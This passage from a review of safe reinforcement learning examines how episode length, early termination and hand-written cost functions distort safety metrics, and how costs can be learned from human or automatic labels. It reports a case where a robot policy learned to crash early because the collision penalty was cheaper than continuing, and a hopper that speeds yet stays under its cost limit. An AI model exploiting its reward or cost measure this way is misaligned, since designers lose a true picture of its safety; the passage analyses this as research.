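An agent can also have a low total cost because its episodes are short. In Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit task for the one-legged hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls. A hopper that exceeds the speed limit on 24 of 30 steps and then falls has a total cost of 24, which is within the cost limit of 25 even though the hopper was speeding for 80% of the episode.

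Eckel and colleagues observed a similar effect in the first third of training. TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. They conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely in this period. However, the gap is small enough that the difference in batch size could explain it, since TRPO-Lagrangian again had 10 episodes per batch. Dividing total cost by the number of steps in that period would correct for short episodes without being affected by batch size.

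Researchers sometimes choose to end episodes early. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that people usually stop when they meet danger and rarely learn to behave safely within it. They therefore convert the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with early termination and the same optimal value. An agent trained this way gets little practice at leaving a hazard, which could matter if it later enters one and nobody resets the environment.

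Stopping episodes at the cost limit can also make a results table misleading. *OmniSafe* (2023), which presents a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, notes that some methods have a cost of exactly 25.00 because their episodes stop at the limit. This figure reflects the stopping rule and doesn't show what the agent would have done if the episode had continued.

Ending episodes early can even encourage collisions. In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode at the first collision, and the policy without the proximity penalty eventually collided in every training episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. A likely cause is that the collision penalty of 0.2 equalled only four steps of the time penalty, so an agent that hadn't yet learned to reach the goal lost less reward by crashing early.

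### Does a separate cost only move the problem?

These omissions support the objection that a separate cost only moves the specification problem. Ray and colleagues discuss this objection in the context of alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. They acknowledge that hand-written specifications can fail to penalise unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage harm.

They reply that people's judgements could supply the cost instead. They expect this to be easier when goals and prohibitions are separate, because the learner then searches a narrower set of possible rules. They also expect prohibitions to transfer better, since a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, while a rule against striking people still applies.

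The reply is reasonable, but designers still have to choose what the cost measures, and that choice affects transfer. A cost of 1 for any contact with a person would suit many factory robots, but it would forbid the task in *ContactRL*. A limit on force could apply in both settings. The strongest evidence of transfer in the benchmarks comes from the AutoCost search, whose added cost worked on tasks and robots that the search hadn't used. However, the search learned from the simulator's own cost and not from people.

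Researchers have also derived safety signals from human decisions. For *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), people decided when to stop a simulated driver, using guidelines kept vague to allow different judgements. A model trained on 512 of these examples predicted when a person would intervene. These labels could cover near misses and reckless speed without a hand-written formula. However, a decision to stop doesn't show how serious the danger was.

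More recent work needs fewer labels. Gelo and colleagues intend their method for human supervisors or automatic monitors, but in their experiments an automatic rule supplied the labels. On the simulated highway, the rule marked a step as unsafe when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. The learned cost therefore covered near misses only because a programmer had written a rule for them. Gelo and colleagues leave feedback about severity to future work.

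Programmers can also assign costs to named events. The *Cost Function* documentation page for MASA-Safe-RL, a safe reinforcement learning library, gives an example with a cost of 10 for a collision and 0.1 for being near an obstacle, so 100 steps near an obstacle add up to the same cost as one step in collision. The library computes each cost only from the labels that apply at that step, so a fast collision gets the same cost as a slow one unless someone adds a separate label for fast collisions.
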